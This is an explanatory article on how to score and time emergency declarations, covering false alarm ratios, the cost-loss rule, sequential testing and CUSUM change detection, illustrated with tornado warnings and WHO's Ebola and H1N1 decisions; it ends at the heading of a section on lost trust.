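# False alarms, missed alarms and delay in emergency declarations

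## What an emergency declaration is and how it can be wrong

An emergency declaration is a formal statement by an authorized body that an emergency exists, and it brings money, legal powers or duties. Governments declare emergencies over floods, storms and epidemics, and the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, declares them over outbreaks that threaten to cross borders. After WHO declared an influenza pandemic in 2009, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe complained in *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010) that WHO had "vastly overestimated" its seriousness, causing unjustified fears and wasting public money. After WHO declared an emergency over Ebola in West Africa in 2014, the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts set up at the request of WHO's Executive Board, found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in the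 declaration.

### Warnings, declarations and certifications

A *warning* alerts people to a danger so that they can protect themselves. When the US National Weather Service warns of a tornado that never comes, the people who took shelter lose a few minutes, and they are the same people the warning would have protected if the tornado had come.

A *declaration* goes further, because it requires other parties to pay, act or obey. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind all WHO member states, the WHO Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) on the advice of an Emergency Committee of outside experts.

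A *certification* is narrower. It is a finding that a trigger, meaning a condition the parties stated in advance, has occurred. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel suggested insurance against the economic damage of an outbreak, as an incentive for countries to report outbreaks early. Such insurance could use certification, because a person or body, the certifier, would have to confirm that the insured condition had occurred.

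One body often does more than one of these jobs, but the errors still differ. Suppose an insurance contract pays once a country has 500 confirmed cases of a new disease. The certifier correctly counts 500 cases, but the disease turns out to be no worse than a cold. The alarm was false even though the finding was right, and the fault lies with whoever wrote the trigger. The same trigger can also miss an emergency. If the disease kills 300 people in districts with no laboratory to confirm cases, the certifier will correctly report that the trigger has not been met.

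WHO can also warn governments without declaring an emergency. *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015), a commentary from the London policy institute Chatham House, points out that the Director-General alerts governments just by convening the Emergency Committee. She had by then convened it nine times over MERS, a respiratory disease, without ever declaring a PHEIC. A count of declarations alone would miss these warnings. She did not convene the committee on Ebola until August 2014, so Chatham House found that WHO had failed to give an earlier warning as well as declaring the emergency late.

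### The four outcomes of a yes-or-no alarm

An alarm that is either on or off has four possible outcomes. Suppose 100 tornadoes strike a region in a year and forecasters issue 240 warnings. Sixty of the tornadoes get one warning each, and the other 40 get none.

| | Event occurs | Event does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm raised** | Hit (60) | False alarm (180) |
| **No alarm raised** | Missed alarm (40) | Correct negative (unknown) |

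Forecasters draw three standard measures from such a table:

- The *probability of detection* is the share of real events that somebody warned of: 60 / 100, or 60 percent.
- The *false alarm ratio* is the share of warnings that were false alarms: 180 / 240, or 75 percent.
- The *false alarm rate* is the share of safe occasions on which a warning went out all the same: 180 divided by the sum of false alarms and correct negatives. Nobody can work it out from the figures above, because they do not include the safe occasions on which forecasters rightly kept quiet.

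For daily rain forecasts, the number of occasions without an event is easy to find, because each day is one occasion. CAWCR, an Australian partnership for weather and climate research, gives an invented year in which forecasters predict rain on 120 days and are wrong on 38 of them, while 260 days stay dry. The false alarm ratio is 38 / 120, or 32 percent, and the false alarm rate is 38 / 260, or 15 percent. Tornadoes have no such natural unit. If the region in the first example has 9,000 safe county-days, the false alarm rate is 2 percent, but counting county-hours instead brings it below a tenth of a percent with no change in the forecasts. Emergency declarations are even harder to count this way, since it is hard to say on how many occasions WHO has *not* declared a PHEIC. One can usually state a false alarm ratio for a declaring body, but to state a false alarm rate, somebody must first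 decide what counts as an occasion.

Researchers often confuse the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues wrote "rate" where they meant "ratio" in *False Alarms and Close Calls* (2007), a paper on how to score weather warnings. They published a correction, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), for which they surveyed American Meteorological Society journals from 2001 to 2007. Of the 26 articles that used the terms, 10 used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions.

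Overall accuracy, the share of all occasions on which the forecast was right, is a poor measure of a warning service. CAWCR notes that the most common category dominates the score, and for rare dangers that category is "nothing happened". With 9,000 safe county-days and 100 on which a tornado strikes, the forecasters in the example are right 97.6 percent of the time, while a service that never issued a warning would be right 98.9 percent.

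Any of the three measures can mislead when read alone, because an agency could detect every event by warning constantly or avoid all false alarms by never warning. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) found a milder case of this in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, a study for the inspector general of the US Department of Commerce. The National Weather Service aims for a false alarm ratio of at most 71 percent in its tornado warnings, and after 2011 it met that goal in 9 of 12 years. Over the same years it repeatedly missed its goals for detection (at least 72 percent) and advance notice (at least 13 minutes). The evaluators could not establish the cause, though they cite research suggesting that forecasters had begun to demand stronger evidence before issuing a warning.

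### Delay as a separate error

The table has no column for time, so an alarm that comes too late to help can be counted as a hit. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) reports that until October 2007 the National Weather Service counted a tornado as detected if the warning came at any time before the tornado ended. Under that rule, a system that warned of every tornado only once it was on the ground would have had a perfect probability of detection. In 2016 forecasters warned of 50 percent of tornadoes before touchdown and another 14 percent while the tornado was under way, and issued no warning for the remaining 36 percent. The detection rate was therefore 64 percent if warnings issued after touchdown are included, or 50 percent without them.

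One might hope to repair this by reporting the average lead time, i.e. the notice that warnings give. The old official average, however, entered a zero for every tornado without advance warning, which made it a product of two things:

mean lead time = share of tornadoes warned in advance × mean notice for those tornadoes

The official figure for tornado warning time rose over the first half of the record, which begins in 1986. Brooks and Correia found that when forecasters did warn of a tornado in advance, the average notice was about 19 minutes and showed no trend from 1986 to 2011. The official figure rose because forecasters were warning of more tornadoes in advance.

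The method that replaced it averages the notice over every minute of the tornado's life, so a warning issued after touchdown can still be recorded as advance notice. Bewley and colleagues describe a tornado near Dallas on 13 December 2022 that stayed on the ground for 16 minutes, with a warning 7 minutes after touchdown. The official lead time was 2.65 minutes. The arithmetic appears to be that 16 minutes make 17 one-minute marks, of which the first seven count as zero and the other ten count as 0 to 9 minutes, and 45 / 17 is 2.65. According to the Northern Tornadoes Project's *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment* (2025), Canada's national weather agency has separate targets for detection (at least half of tornadoes) and timing (at least ten minutes' notice 60 percent of the time).

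For emergencies that last longer than a tornado, it helps to split delay into three parts. *Detection delay* runs from the onset of the emergency to when somebody first recognises it, *decision delay* from recognition to declaration, and *response delay* from declaration to effective action. Suppose an outbreak spreads for 40 days before a laboratory identifies it, a committee takes another 10 days to declare an emergency, and treatment centres open 50 days after that. A committee that worked twice as fast would cut the 100-day delay by 5 days. But decision delay was a large part of the complaint about the 2014 Ebola response. Medical Xpress (2015) reported that the Ebola panel could not see why early warnings from May to July had produced no adequate response. WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August.

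A late declaration can reasonably be counted as missed once it can no longer change the outcome. When that happens depends on the response delay. If treatment centres take 50 days to open, a declaration made 30 days before the peak of the epidemic is too late to have them ready for it.

### Hard cases

All of this presupposes that somebody can say afterwards whether the event took place, which is often the difficult part.

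Barnes and colleagues objected that the usual scoring counts every warning as right or wrong and gives forecasters no credit for one that was nearly right. If a tornado touches down a kilometre outside the warned area, strict scoring records both a false alarm and a missed tornado, even though the forecast was rather good. Their model of warning accuracy uses degrees instead, placing close calls between accurate warnings and plain false alarms. This is fairer, but somebody must judge how accurate a warning has to be to count as a close call, and a body that grades itself has every reason to record close calls where others would see false alarms. The grades are most useful when somebody outside the body has set the limits beforehand, e.g. as a distance or a range of severity.

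People confuse false alarms with *near misses*. *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a PrepareCenter briefing note by Brenda Mackie for the Warning Research Centre at University College London, defines a near miss as an event that came without a warning and could have caused harm but did not. A near miss is a missed alarm if the alarm is meant to warn of a hazard, but a correct negative if it is meant to warn of harm. The National Weather Service judges its warnings by whether a tornado occurred, so an unwarned tornado over empty farmland counts as a miss. Bewley and colleagues criticise the lack of any official measure of lives and property saved.

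An event can also occur but be milder than announced. This was the complaint about 2009, when an influenza pandemic did spread but its seriousness was disputed. By the strict definition there was no false alarm, but those who spent money because of the announced severity may have a real grievance. Yes-or-no scoring does not account for severity. A tornado warning counts as correct whether the tornado lifts a few roof tiles or flattens a town, and weaker tornadoes make up 97 percent of those confirmed since 2008, so averages mostly describe performance on them. Bewley and colleagues found that the Service had met its lead-time goal for the most damaging tornadoes all along, including in years when it missed the goal overall. If a declaration names an event but not its severity, nobody can say afterwards how far off it was.

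An alarm is arguably hardest to score when people avert the danger because they heeded it. A forecaster cannot change whether a tornado comes, but an early declaration may change the course of an epidemic. If it brings money and staff, few people may fall ill, and the record then shows an alarm followed by very little. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel observed that the worst projections of Ebola cases did not come to pass, and that better control became possible once resources arrived. Such an alarm should count as a hit, because the right comparison is with what would have happened had nobody responded. Since nobody can observe that, any organization that has raised a false alarm can offer the same excuse. The claim therefore needs outside support, such as the course of the disease in places that did not act, or a forecast of the effects of inaction recorded before the response began.

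### Wrong decisions and unlucky ones

Whether it was right to raise an alarm is a separate question from whether the alarm matched the event, because the certifier has to decide on the evidence available before the outcome is known. PrepareCenter compares a sound warning to fire insurance, which is not a mistake just because the house doesn't burn. Suppose a certifier has good grounds to put the chance of a deadly epidemic at 30 percent, and a false alarm would do little harm compared with a missed one. The certifier should declare an emergency, even though in seven out of ten such cases the declaration will prove unlucky and no epidemic will come. CAWCR makes a similar point about fog at airports, where the consequences of missing fog are so serious that forecasters may be justified in deliberately predicting it too often. A false alarm ratio of 75 percent is therefore not enough to show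 bad judgment without knowing how much harm false and missed alarms do.

On 13 January 2018, a state employee in Hawaii sent phones across the islands a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The decision was wrong by any standard, because there was no missile and no evidence of one. PrepareCenter cites research that found lingering symptoms of traumatic stress among people who received the alert.

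Most disputed alarms lie somewhere between these cases, and the insurance comparison is of limited help in judging them. A household pays its own premium and knows the price, whereas the burdens of a declaration can fall on people who had no say in it. Actuaries can also check their estimate of fire risk against thousands of houses. A body that declares an emergency every few years has too few cases to show that events it considers 30 percent likely happen about 30 percent of the time. Its decisions have to be judged instead from the record made on the day, which should show what the certifier knew, how probable it thought the emergency was, and how much harm it expected from each kind of error. Without that record, the certifier can excuse any false alarm as bad luck, and critics can call a reasonable but unlucky decision incompetent.

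A bad decision can also go unnoticed because of luck. If a certifier does not declare an emergency despite strong evidence, and the danger then passes, the decision was still wrong, but the case counts as a correct negative in the table and is unlikely to lead to an inquiry.

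## When to declare, given the costs of error and of waiting

Meteorologists have a simple rule that uses the harms of a false alarm and a missed alarm to set the probability threshold at which the certifier should declare an emergency.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose declaring an emergency costs C whether or not the emergency is real, and prevents a loss L if it is.

| | Emergency | No emergency |
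|---|---|---|
| **Declare** | C | C |
| **Do not declare** | L | 0 |

If the certifier thinks that the emergency has probability p, then declaring costs C for certain and keeping quiet costs pL on average. Declaring is cheaper when pL is greater than C, which gives the rule:

declare if p > C / L

*GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, credits this model to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. With C = 1 and L = 20, the threshold is 5 percent. Over 100 occasions when the probability is 6 percent, declaring every time costs 100, while never declaring costs 6 × 20 = 120. The certifier does better by declaring, even though 94 of the 100 declarations are false alarms.

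*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10, a false alarm costs $60. If a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, a missed wolf costs $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent, and up to 90 percent of his shouts could be false without his having made a mistake. The villagers in the fable lost patience at a false-alarm rate of about 67 percent. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, an online retelling, the boy shouts the probability itself, and the villagers still call him an alarmist when no wolf appears.

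With a threshold of 5 percent, fewer than 95 percent of declarations should be false alarms, because the probability will often be well above the threshold. In the simplest case that Roulston and Smith consider, forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, and a 5 percent threshold produces a false alarm ratio of 47.5 percent. Bodies that watch for rare emergencies mostly deal with small probabilities, so their ratio would be higher. Outsiders therefore cannot work out a body's threshold from its false alarm ratio alone.

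L is only the part of the emergency's harm that declaring would prevent. If an epidemic would do 20 units of damage and a declaration would avert half of it, L is 10 and the threshold doubles to 10 percent. Once most of the harm is done, L may be so small that even near-certainty does not justify declaring. C includes lost trade and needless fear as well as the money spent. It arguably also includes lost credibility, which Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, call an "implicit cost" of false alarms.

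The ratio also differs between users, as *GenCast* points out for weather forecasts. A hospital that can cheaply postpone operations might want to act at a probability of 2 percent, while an airline that would have to ground its fleet might want to wait for 40 percent. Roulston and Smith argue that a forecaster who gives a plain yes or no assumes a cost-loss ratio for everyone else, and that publishing the probability would let users choose their own. This works less well for declarations with legal effects, because an insurer either pays or does not. Somebody has to choose the ratio for such declarations, though it can differ for each response.

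The rule also assumes the probabilities are calibrated, meaning events the certifier considers 5 percent likely happen about 5 percent of the time. If a nervous certifier says "5 percent" when the true figure is 1 percent, each declaration at the threshold costs 1 and saves only 0.2 on average. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) gives the same formula for deciding when to treat roads, but tests how much the forecasts could be worth at many cost-loss ratios instead of using the formula as an operational threshold.

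### What an alarm is worth when emergencies are rare

Certifiers usually work from indicators, such as the number of patients with fever, rather than from a stated probability of an emergency. These indicators run higher in an emergency but also rise for harmless reasons. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1950s, describes how well a decision-maker can use such an indicator to tell emergencies from quiet occasions. In the standard model, readings from quiet occasions form one bell curve, and readings from emergencies form an overlapping one centred on a higher value. The certifier picks a cut-off and raises the alarm at any reading above it.

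Lowering the cut-off detects more emergencies but also produces more false alarms. The *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots the probability of detection against the false alarm rate for every possible cut-off, from never raising the alarm to always raising it. Changing the cut-off only moves the certifier along this curve. To detect more emergencies at the same false alarm rate, the certifier needs a better indicator, one whose bell curves overlap less.

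Suppose that at one cut-off the probability of detection is 90 percent and the false alarm rate is 5 percent, and that an emergency is under way on 1 percent of occasions. Out of 10,000 occasions, 100 are emergencies, and they set off 90 alarms. The other 9,900 set off 495 false alarms. Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, so the probability of an emergency after an alarm is about 15 percent and the false alarm ratio is about 85 percent. Many people expect a much higher probability from an indicator with these error rates, because they overlook the base rate, which is how rare emergencies are. But a certifier with C = 1 and L = 20 should still declare, because 15 percent is three times the threshold of 5 percent.

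A different cut-off might reduce the total loss. The table below covers 1,000 occasions, ten of them emergencies. It assumes two bell curves of equal width that reproduce the 90 and 5 percent figures at a cut-off of 1.64. Each declaration adds 1 to the loss and each missed emergency adds 20.

| Cut-off (standard deviations above the quiet average) | Emergencies detected, of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Total cost |
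|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9.7 | 157 | 6% | 172 |
| 1.64 | 9.0 | 50 | 15% | 79 |
| 2.00 | 8.2 | 23 | 27% | 66 |
| 2.33 | 7.3 | 10 | 42% | 72 |
| 3.09 | 4.3 | 1 | 81% | 118 |

Never declaring would result in a loss of 200. The loss is smallest at a cut-off close to 2.00, where nearly three quarters of the alarms are false. A reading exactly at that cut-off means the probability of an emergency is about 5 percent, as the cost-loss rule requires, but most of the readings that set off an alarm are stronger. At a cut-off of 3.09, only one alarm in five would be false, which would give the certifier an excellent reputation for accuracy, but the certifier would miss more than half of the emergencies.

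The same alarm can help one user and harm another. *Predictability and economic value*, a text from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, shows that a forecast's value depends on the user's cost-loss ratio and the base rate as well as on the two error rates. For a user who loses only 5 from a missed emergency, acting on every alarm at the 1.64 cut-off would cost about 64, while ignoring them all would cost 50. According to CAWCR, the forecast is worth most to users whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate, which here means a user who would lose 100 from a missed emergency. That user gets 85 percent of the saving a perfect forecast would bring.

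### Adding up evidence

The certifier can often look again. In the example, an alarm is 18 times as likely during an emergency as on a quiet occasion (90 / 5). Statisticians call this number the *likelihood ratio*, and it multiplies the odds. Odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, a probability of 15 percent, as found above. A second alarm multiplies the odds by 18 again and brings the probability to 77 percent, but only if it is independent of the first. If two laboratories used the same contaminated reagent, the second alarm adds little evidence.

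Multiplying ratios is the same as adding their logarithms, so statisticians keep a running total of log-likelihood ratios, measured in *nats*, the unit of the natural logarithm. A likelihood ratio of 18 adds 2.9 nats. Evidence against an emergency subtracts from the total.

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald built a test on this total. The tester updates the total after every observation, declares an emergency if it reaches an upper limit, dismisses the alarm if it falls to a lower limit, and otherwise keeps observing. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain in *Beyond boundaries*, a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, that no test with the same error probabilities needs fewer observations on average, whether or not there is an emergency. This holds if the observations are independent and all follow one distribution. An upper limit of 3 nats keeps the chance of a false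 declaration below about 5 percent.

The certifier can also use the total to estimate how long it will take to meet a given standard of proof. Starting from a probability of 1 percent, the certifier needs 1.7 nats of evidence to reach 5 percent, 4.6 to reach 50 percent and 6.8 to reach 90 percent. If a real emergency yields 0.5 nats a week on average, these take about 3, 9 and 14 weeks respectively. If the harm doubles every three weeks, it will be about eleven times as large when the certifier reaches 90 percent as it was at 5 percent.

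Wald's tester checks after every observation and a committee meets only occasionally, but this difference need not matter much. Bartroff and Tartakovsky report Lorden's 1983 finding that a test with at most three stages can do almost as well as one that checks continuously, when the permitted error probabilities are very small.

### Detecting when an emergency begins

Wald's test assumes that the emergency was there from the first observation or is not there at all. A surveillance office has a harder task, because it watches for something that might begin next week or in ten years. Statisticians call this problem *quickest change detection*. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, trace it back to quality control in factories. Shewhart's control charts raised an alarm when a single measurement fell outside fixed limits. This was simple, but it was slow to reveal small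 changes because it ignored all earlier measurements. Page proposed adding them up instead. His *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, works as follows:

1. Start with a total of zero.
2. Each week, add the log-likelihood ratio of the new data.
3. If the total is below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Declare when the total reaches a height h.

Suppose that a weekly reading averages 0 in quiet times and 1 in an emergency, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The log-likelihood ratio is then the reading minus 0.5. An average quiet week takes 0.5 nats off the total and an average emergency week adds 0.5. Here is an invented run of seven weeks with h = 3:

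| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading** | 0.2 | −0.6 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| **Log-likelihood ratio** | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.9 | +0.4 | +1.6 |
| **Total** | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

The certifier declares in week 7, even though no single reading was remarkable and a control chart with its limit at 2.5 would not have raised an alarm.

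Resetting the total to zero whenever it falls below zero keeps a long quiet period from delaying the alarm for a new emergency. Without the reset, 100 quiet weeks would lower the total to about −50, and an outbreak that began in week 101 would take another 100 weeks just to bring the total back to zero.

Comparing CUSUM with other methods requires a measure of delay, which is hard to choose when nobody knows how likely an emergency is to begin in any particular week. Lorden used the worst case: the average delay under the least favourable onset and the least favourable earlier data. He sought the rule that makes this delay shortest among all rules whose mean time between false alarms is at least some chosen length. For CUSUM, the worst case is an emergency that begins when the running total is at zero. Lorden proved that CUSUM comes close to the best possible delay as false alarms become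 rare, and Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal by this criterion.

Worst-case delay is a severe standard. Veeravalli and Banerjee cite work showing that it fits an adversary who can see the data and choose when to strike, which describes a saboteur better than a virus. The survey *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) notes that rival methods with the same mean time between false alarms are faster than CUSUM for many onset times. If the certifier has a probability for when the emergency might start, a method by Shiryaev is much closer to the cost-loss rule, because it declares once the probability that the emergency has started reaches a fixed level.

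### The price of fewer false alarms

Raising the height h makes false alarms rarer and detection slower, but at very different rates. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives e^h as a lower bound for the mean time to a false alarm. The detection delay is about h / D, where D is the average information, in nats, that each period adds once the emergency has begun.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), a paper on detecting when a language model starts to make things up, explains how the delay before an alarm depends on the false alarm rate. An observer who allows only one false alarm in γ periods has to collect ln γ nats of evidence before raising the alarm, which takes ln γ / D periods at D nats per period. The paper estimates D at about 3.5 nats per token (a word or piece of a word), so its detector can respond almost at once. A body that watches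 an epidemic through weekly case reports will usually learn far more slowly.

If evidence accumulates at 0.5 nats a week, allowing one false alarm in 100 weeks requires a threshold height of 4.6 and leads to a delay of about 9 weeks. Allowing one in 1,000 weeks requires a height of 6.9 and leads to a delay of about 14 weeks. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds less than five weeks to the delay, but if the harm doubles every three weeks, the emergency almost triples in size during that added time.

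If harm grows at a continuous rate r, its size at declaration is proportional to γ^(r/D), where γ is the time between false alarms and D is the rate at which information arrives. Harm that doubles every three weeks has r = 0.23 a week. With D = 0.5, the exponent is 0.46, so harm at declaration grows roughly with the square root of the time between false alarms. If harm grew as fast as information arrived (r = D), making false alarms ten times rarer would make each emergency ten times larger when declared.

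Whether the stricter standard is better again depends on C and L. Suppose one real emergency begins about every 1,000 weeks. Over that time, the stricter standard avoids about nine false alarms, but it lets the emergency grow to 24 times its original size, instead of 8 times, before anyone declares it. It is the better choice only if nine false alarms do more harm than the extra growth.

Better information can reduce both false alarms and delay. If more laboratories or faster reporting raised D from 0.5 to 1 nat a week, the certifier could have one false alarm in 1,000 weeks with a delay of 7 weeks. Both the false alarm rate and the delay would be lower than under the laxer standard at 0.5 nats. Weak signals take longer to detect. In an illustration by Veeravalli and Banerjee, the average reading shifts by only a tenth of a standard deviation, and detecting the change takes about 500 observations,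 or nearly ten years of weekly data.

These formulas are approximations, and they are least accurate when the certifier accepts frequent false alarms. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated Shiryaev's method with a shift of one standard deviation, which provides 0.5 nats of information per observation. Cutting the probability of a false alarm from 12 percent to 0.6 percent raised the average delay from 6.9 to 13.9 observations. The formula had predicted delays of 10.3 and 16.6.

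A mean of one false alarm in 100 weeks may sound more reassuring than it should, because it implies about a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, compared with 5 percent under the stricter standard. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that the wait for a false alarm approximately follows an exponential distribution, which gives these percentages and also means that a long quiet spell does not make a false alarm any more or less likely.

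Standard theory penalises every week of delay equally, which does not suit an epidemic. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* describes Poor's alternative, in which the penalty grows exponentially with delay, and a modified CUSUM that minimises the worst-case penalty. *Decision Support for the Quickest Detection of Critical COVID-19 Phases* (2020), written during the second wave, likewise warns that any delay in noticing exponential growth brings an exponential rise in new cases. In a follow-up, *Quickest Detection and Forecast of Pandemic Outbreaks* (2021), the test from the 2020 paper needed a few days to reveal the start of a wave.

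### Where the formulas fail for rare emergencies

The COVID-19 studies had data from earlier waves to show what a wave looks like, but the first certifier of a new emergency has no such examples. CUSUM needs a distribution for quiet times and another for the emergency. Veeravalli and Banerjee think it is often reasonable to treat the quiet distribution as known, since there is plenty of time to estimate it. For the emergency, they describe methods that estimate the most likely kind of change from the data as it arrives, and others designed for the kind that is hardest to detect. *Non-Parametric Quickest Mean Change Detection* (2021) assumes only that the average will rise above a level chosen in advance.

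All of these methods depend on someone having picked the right numbers to watch. If a new disease causes no fever, even a perfect analysis of fever cases will not reveal it. The quiet distribution can also shift for harmless reasons, such as doctors testing more patients.

The 0.5 nats of information a week is also only an average. An outbreak with only a few cases barely shows in the figures, though it may be obvious a month later. The early weeks therefore add almost nothing to the total, and a certifier who relies on the average rate will overestimate the chance of detecting the emergency while it is small. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (2021) extends the theory to data that keep changing after the onset.

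The costs are often disputed as well. *Quickest Changepoint Detection in General Multistream Stochastic Models* (2023) applies a detection method to Australian COVID-19 data. With the probability of a false detection capped at 1 percent, the average delay was about 10 observations, and the method signalled an outbreak on 9 January 2022. The paper suggests that governments could use such a method when deciding on a national lockdown. But whether 1 percent is the right cap depends on how much harm a needless lockdown does and how much a late one does, and people disagree sharply about both.

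Two sides that disagree about the ratio of L to C can still agree on whether to declare. If one side thinks L is 5 times C and the other thinks it is 100 times C, their thresholds are 20 percent and 1 percent. Both should want a declaration if the probability of an emergency is above 20 percent, and neither should if it is below 1 percent. They need to settle the argument only if the probability falls in between, though for rare emergencies it often will.

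The hardest problem is the lack of repeated trials. A factory can check within days whether its control chart raises one false alarm in 1,000 measurements. A body with weekly data would need about 19 years to collect 1,000 measurements, and the diseases and laboratories would change before it had seen enough false alarms to check the rate. Most bodies also watch for more than one danger. If a body monitors 20 independent threats and allows each one false alarm in 1,000 weeks, it will raise a false alarm about once a year.

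The same lack of cases makes the base rate hard to estimate. In the earlier example, an alarm raised the probability from 1 percent to 15 percent. If the certifier had started from 0.1 percent, the alarm would have raised it to only 1.8 percent, too low to justify declaring. When an emergency has never happened, the certifier has no record from which to judge which starting figure is right.

The cost-loss rule is useful for rare emergencies even when nobody has exact numbers to put into it. The certifier must either declare or not declare, and the rule shows what view of probabilities and costs either choice implies. A body that refuses to declare below a 90 percent probability, for example, is behaving as if a missed emergency were hardly worse than a false alarm. The formulas for delay are likewise best used to compare one standard with another, since the dates they produce are only as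 reliable as the guesses behind them.

### Waiting for more information

The cost-loss rule treats the decision as now or never, when the certifier can usually wait a week and look again. Suppose the probability of an emergency is 10 percent, with C = 1 and L = 20 as before. Declaring now costs 1. Suppose also that a laboratory will settle the question within a week. A certifier who waits will then pay only if the emergency is real, and will pay C plus the extra harm done by the week's delay, d. On average this comes to 0.1 × (1 + d), which is less than 1 as long as d is less than 9. Waiting is therefore better unless one week's delay forfeits almost half of the loss that a declaration could prevent, even though the probability is already twice the threshold. The general condition is:

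wait if d < C × (1 − p) / p

The allowance shrinks quickly as the probability rises. At 50 percent, d has to be less than 1, which is a twentieth of the preventable loss.

Laboratories rarely settle a question completely. If the week brings only the imperfect alarm described earlier, which detects 90 percent of emergencies and has a 5 percent false alarm rate, the certifier can justify waiting if d is less than about 7. Less informative evidence justifies less delay, and evidence justifies none if no likely result would change the decision. A certifier who thinks an emergency is 60 percent likely would need 3.3 nats of contrary evidence to lower that probability to 5 percent, which would take nearly seven quiet weeks at 0.5 nats a week. Waiting one more week would therefore almost certainly lead to the same declaration a week later.

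Sequential testing leads to a similar rule. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe a proposal by Schwarz to keep observing until the expected loss from a wrong decision falls below the loss from making one more observation. They report that this rule is close to optimal when each observation adds little loss. In a growing emergency, each further week of waiting does more harm than the last. A certifier can therefore be right to wait in the first week but wrong to wait in the fourth, even if the uncertainty is the same.

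The case for waiting is stronger when the response is irreversible. Slaughtering a herd is permanent, and moving frail patients out of a hospital may kill some of them. A certifier who waits can still order these measures later. Economists call the benefit of keeping that choice open *option value*. It is largest when good evidence is due soon and the harm is growing slowly.

Waiting can destroy options as well as preserve them, because some harms are irreversible. Health workers may be able to contain a disease while it is in one town, but not once it has reached thirty countries. Irreversibility therefore doesn't always favour waiting. A certifier has to ask whether declaring or waiting risks the larger loss, and which loss would come sooner. If the irreversible harm is large and near, there is a good case for a precautionary declaration, which is one made because nobody can rule the danger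 out.

The response delay makes the deadline for declaring earlier, and a test result that arrives after that deadline cannot help. Before deciding to wait, a certifier should write down which result it is waiting for, when that result is due, and what it would do for each possible outcome. If it cannot name a result that would arrive before the deadline and change its decision, it has no good reason to wait.

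## Whether false alarms make people ignore the next warning

A false alarm may damage the credibility of whoever issued it as well as waste money. Many forecasters worry that people who have sat through several false alarms will stay where they are when a real danger comes. Researchers call this the *cry-wolf effect*. For it to occur, people must notice that an alarm was false, remember it, trust the source less because of it, and do less when the next warning comes. If any of these steps does not happen, false alarms may still be annoying and expensive, but they will not make the next warning less effective.

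Most of the evidence comes from tornado warnings in the United States. False alarms made up 76 percent of these warnings in 2003, according to Barnes and colleagues in *False alarms and close calls*, and 74 percent in the five years to January 2014, according to Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*. Barnes and colleagues questioned the conventional wisdom that false alarms make people less willing to respond. Later studies have found evidence both for and against it.

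### Noticing and remembering false alarms

Trainor and colleagues point out that the National Weather Service has no procedure for announcing that a tornado warning was a false alarm and does not publicise its yearly false alarm ratios, so residents have to judge from what they see around them. The researchers interviewed 804 people by telephone between 2008 and 2010, each within about a month of a severe storm or tornado warning in their county. They asked how frequent false alarms were in the area, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time). Almost 65 percent answered 1 or 2, although in most areas more than half of the warnings had been false. After the researchers adjusted for age, trust and other factors, a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict its residents' answers.

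The timing of the interviews may have influenced these answers. The interviews covered 17 weather events, 14 of which involved a confirmed tornado, so many people had just seen a warning come true. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found a similar gap among people who had not necessarily been through a recent storm. They ran four online surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States in the summer of 2016. On average, people guessed that 39 percent of tornado warnings in their area were false alarms, while the actual rate in their counties over the previous five years averaged 87 to 88 percent. The guesses had almost no correlation with the actual rates (about 0.01).

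Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, compared answers to a large regional survey with the official archives of warnings and tornadoes. They found that people's impressions of warning accuracy partly reflected what had happened where they lived, but also depended on their knowledge and demographic characteristics. Residents may therefore learn something from the local record, even if they cannot give a sensible figure for how accurate the warnings are.

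People find it hard to guess their county's false alarm ratio partly because counties are large. Suppose two counties each receive 12 warnings in five years, which is close to the average in the southeastern surveys. Three of the warnings prove correct in one county and one in the other, so their false alarm ratios are 75 and 92 percent. A tornado usually crosses only a small part of a county, so most households in both counties will have received 12 warnings without seeing a tornado. They can't tell from experience which county has the better forecasts.

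People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41 percent described a reasonable warning of something that then did not happen. Another 35 percent described a warning without just cause, and a few of these spoke of lies. About 7 percent thought of a siren test or a malfunction, and 2 percent said there was no such thing as a false alarm. Many residents care whether the forecaster had good grounds, which the official ratio does not measure. But people's definitions did not predict whether they took protective action.

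### Losing trust

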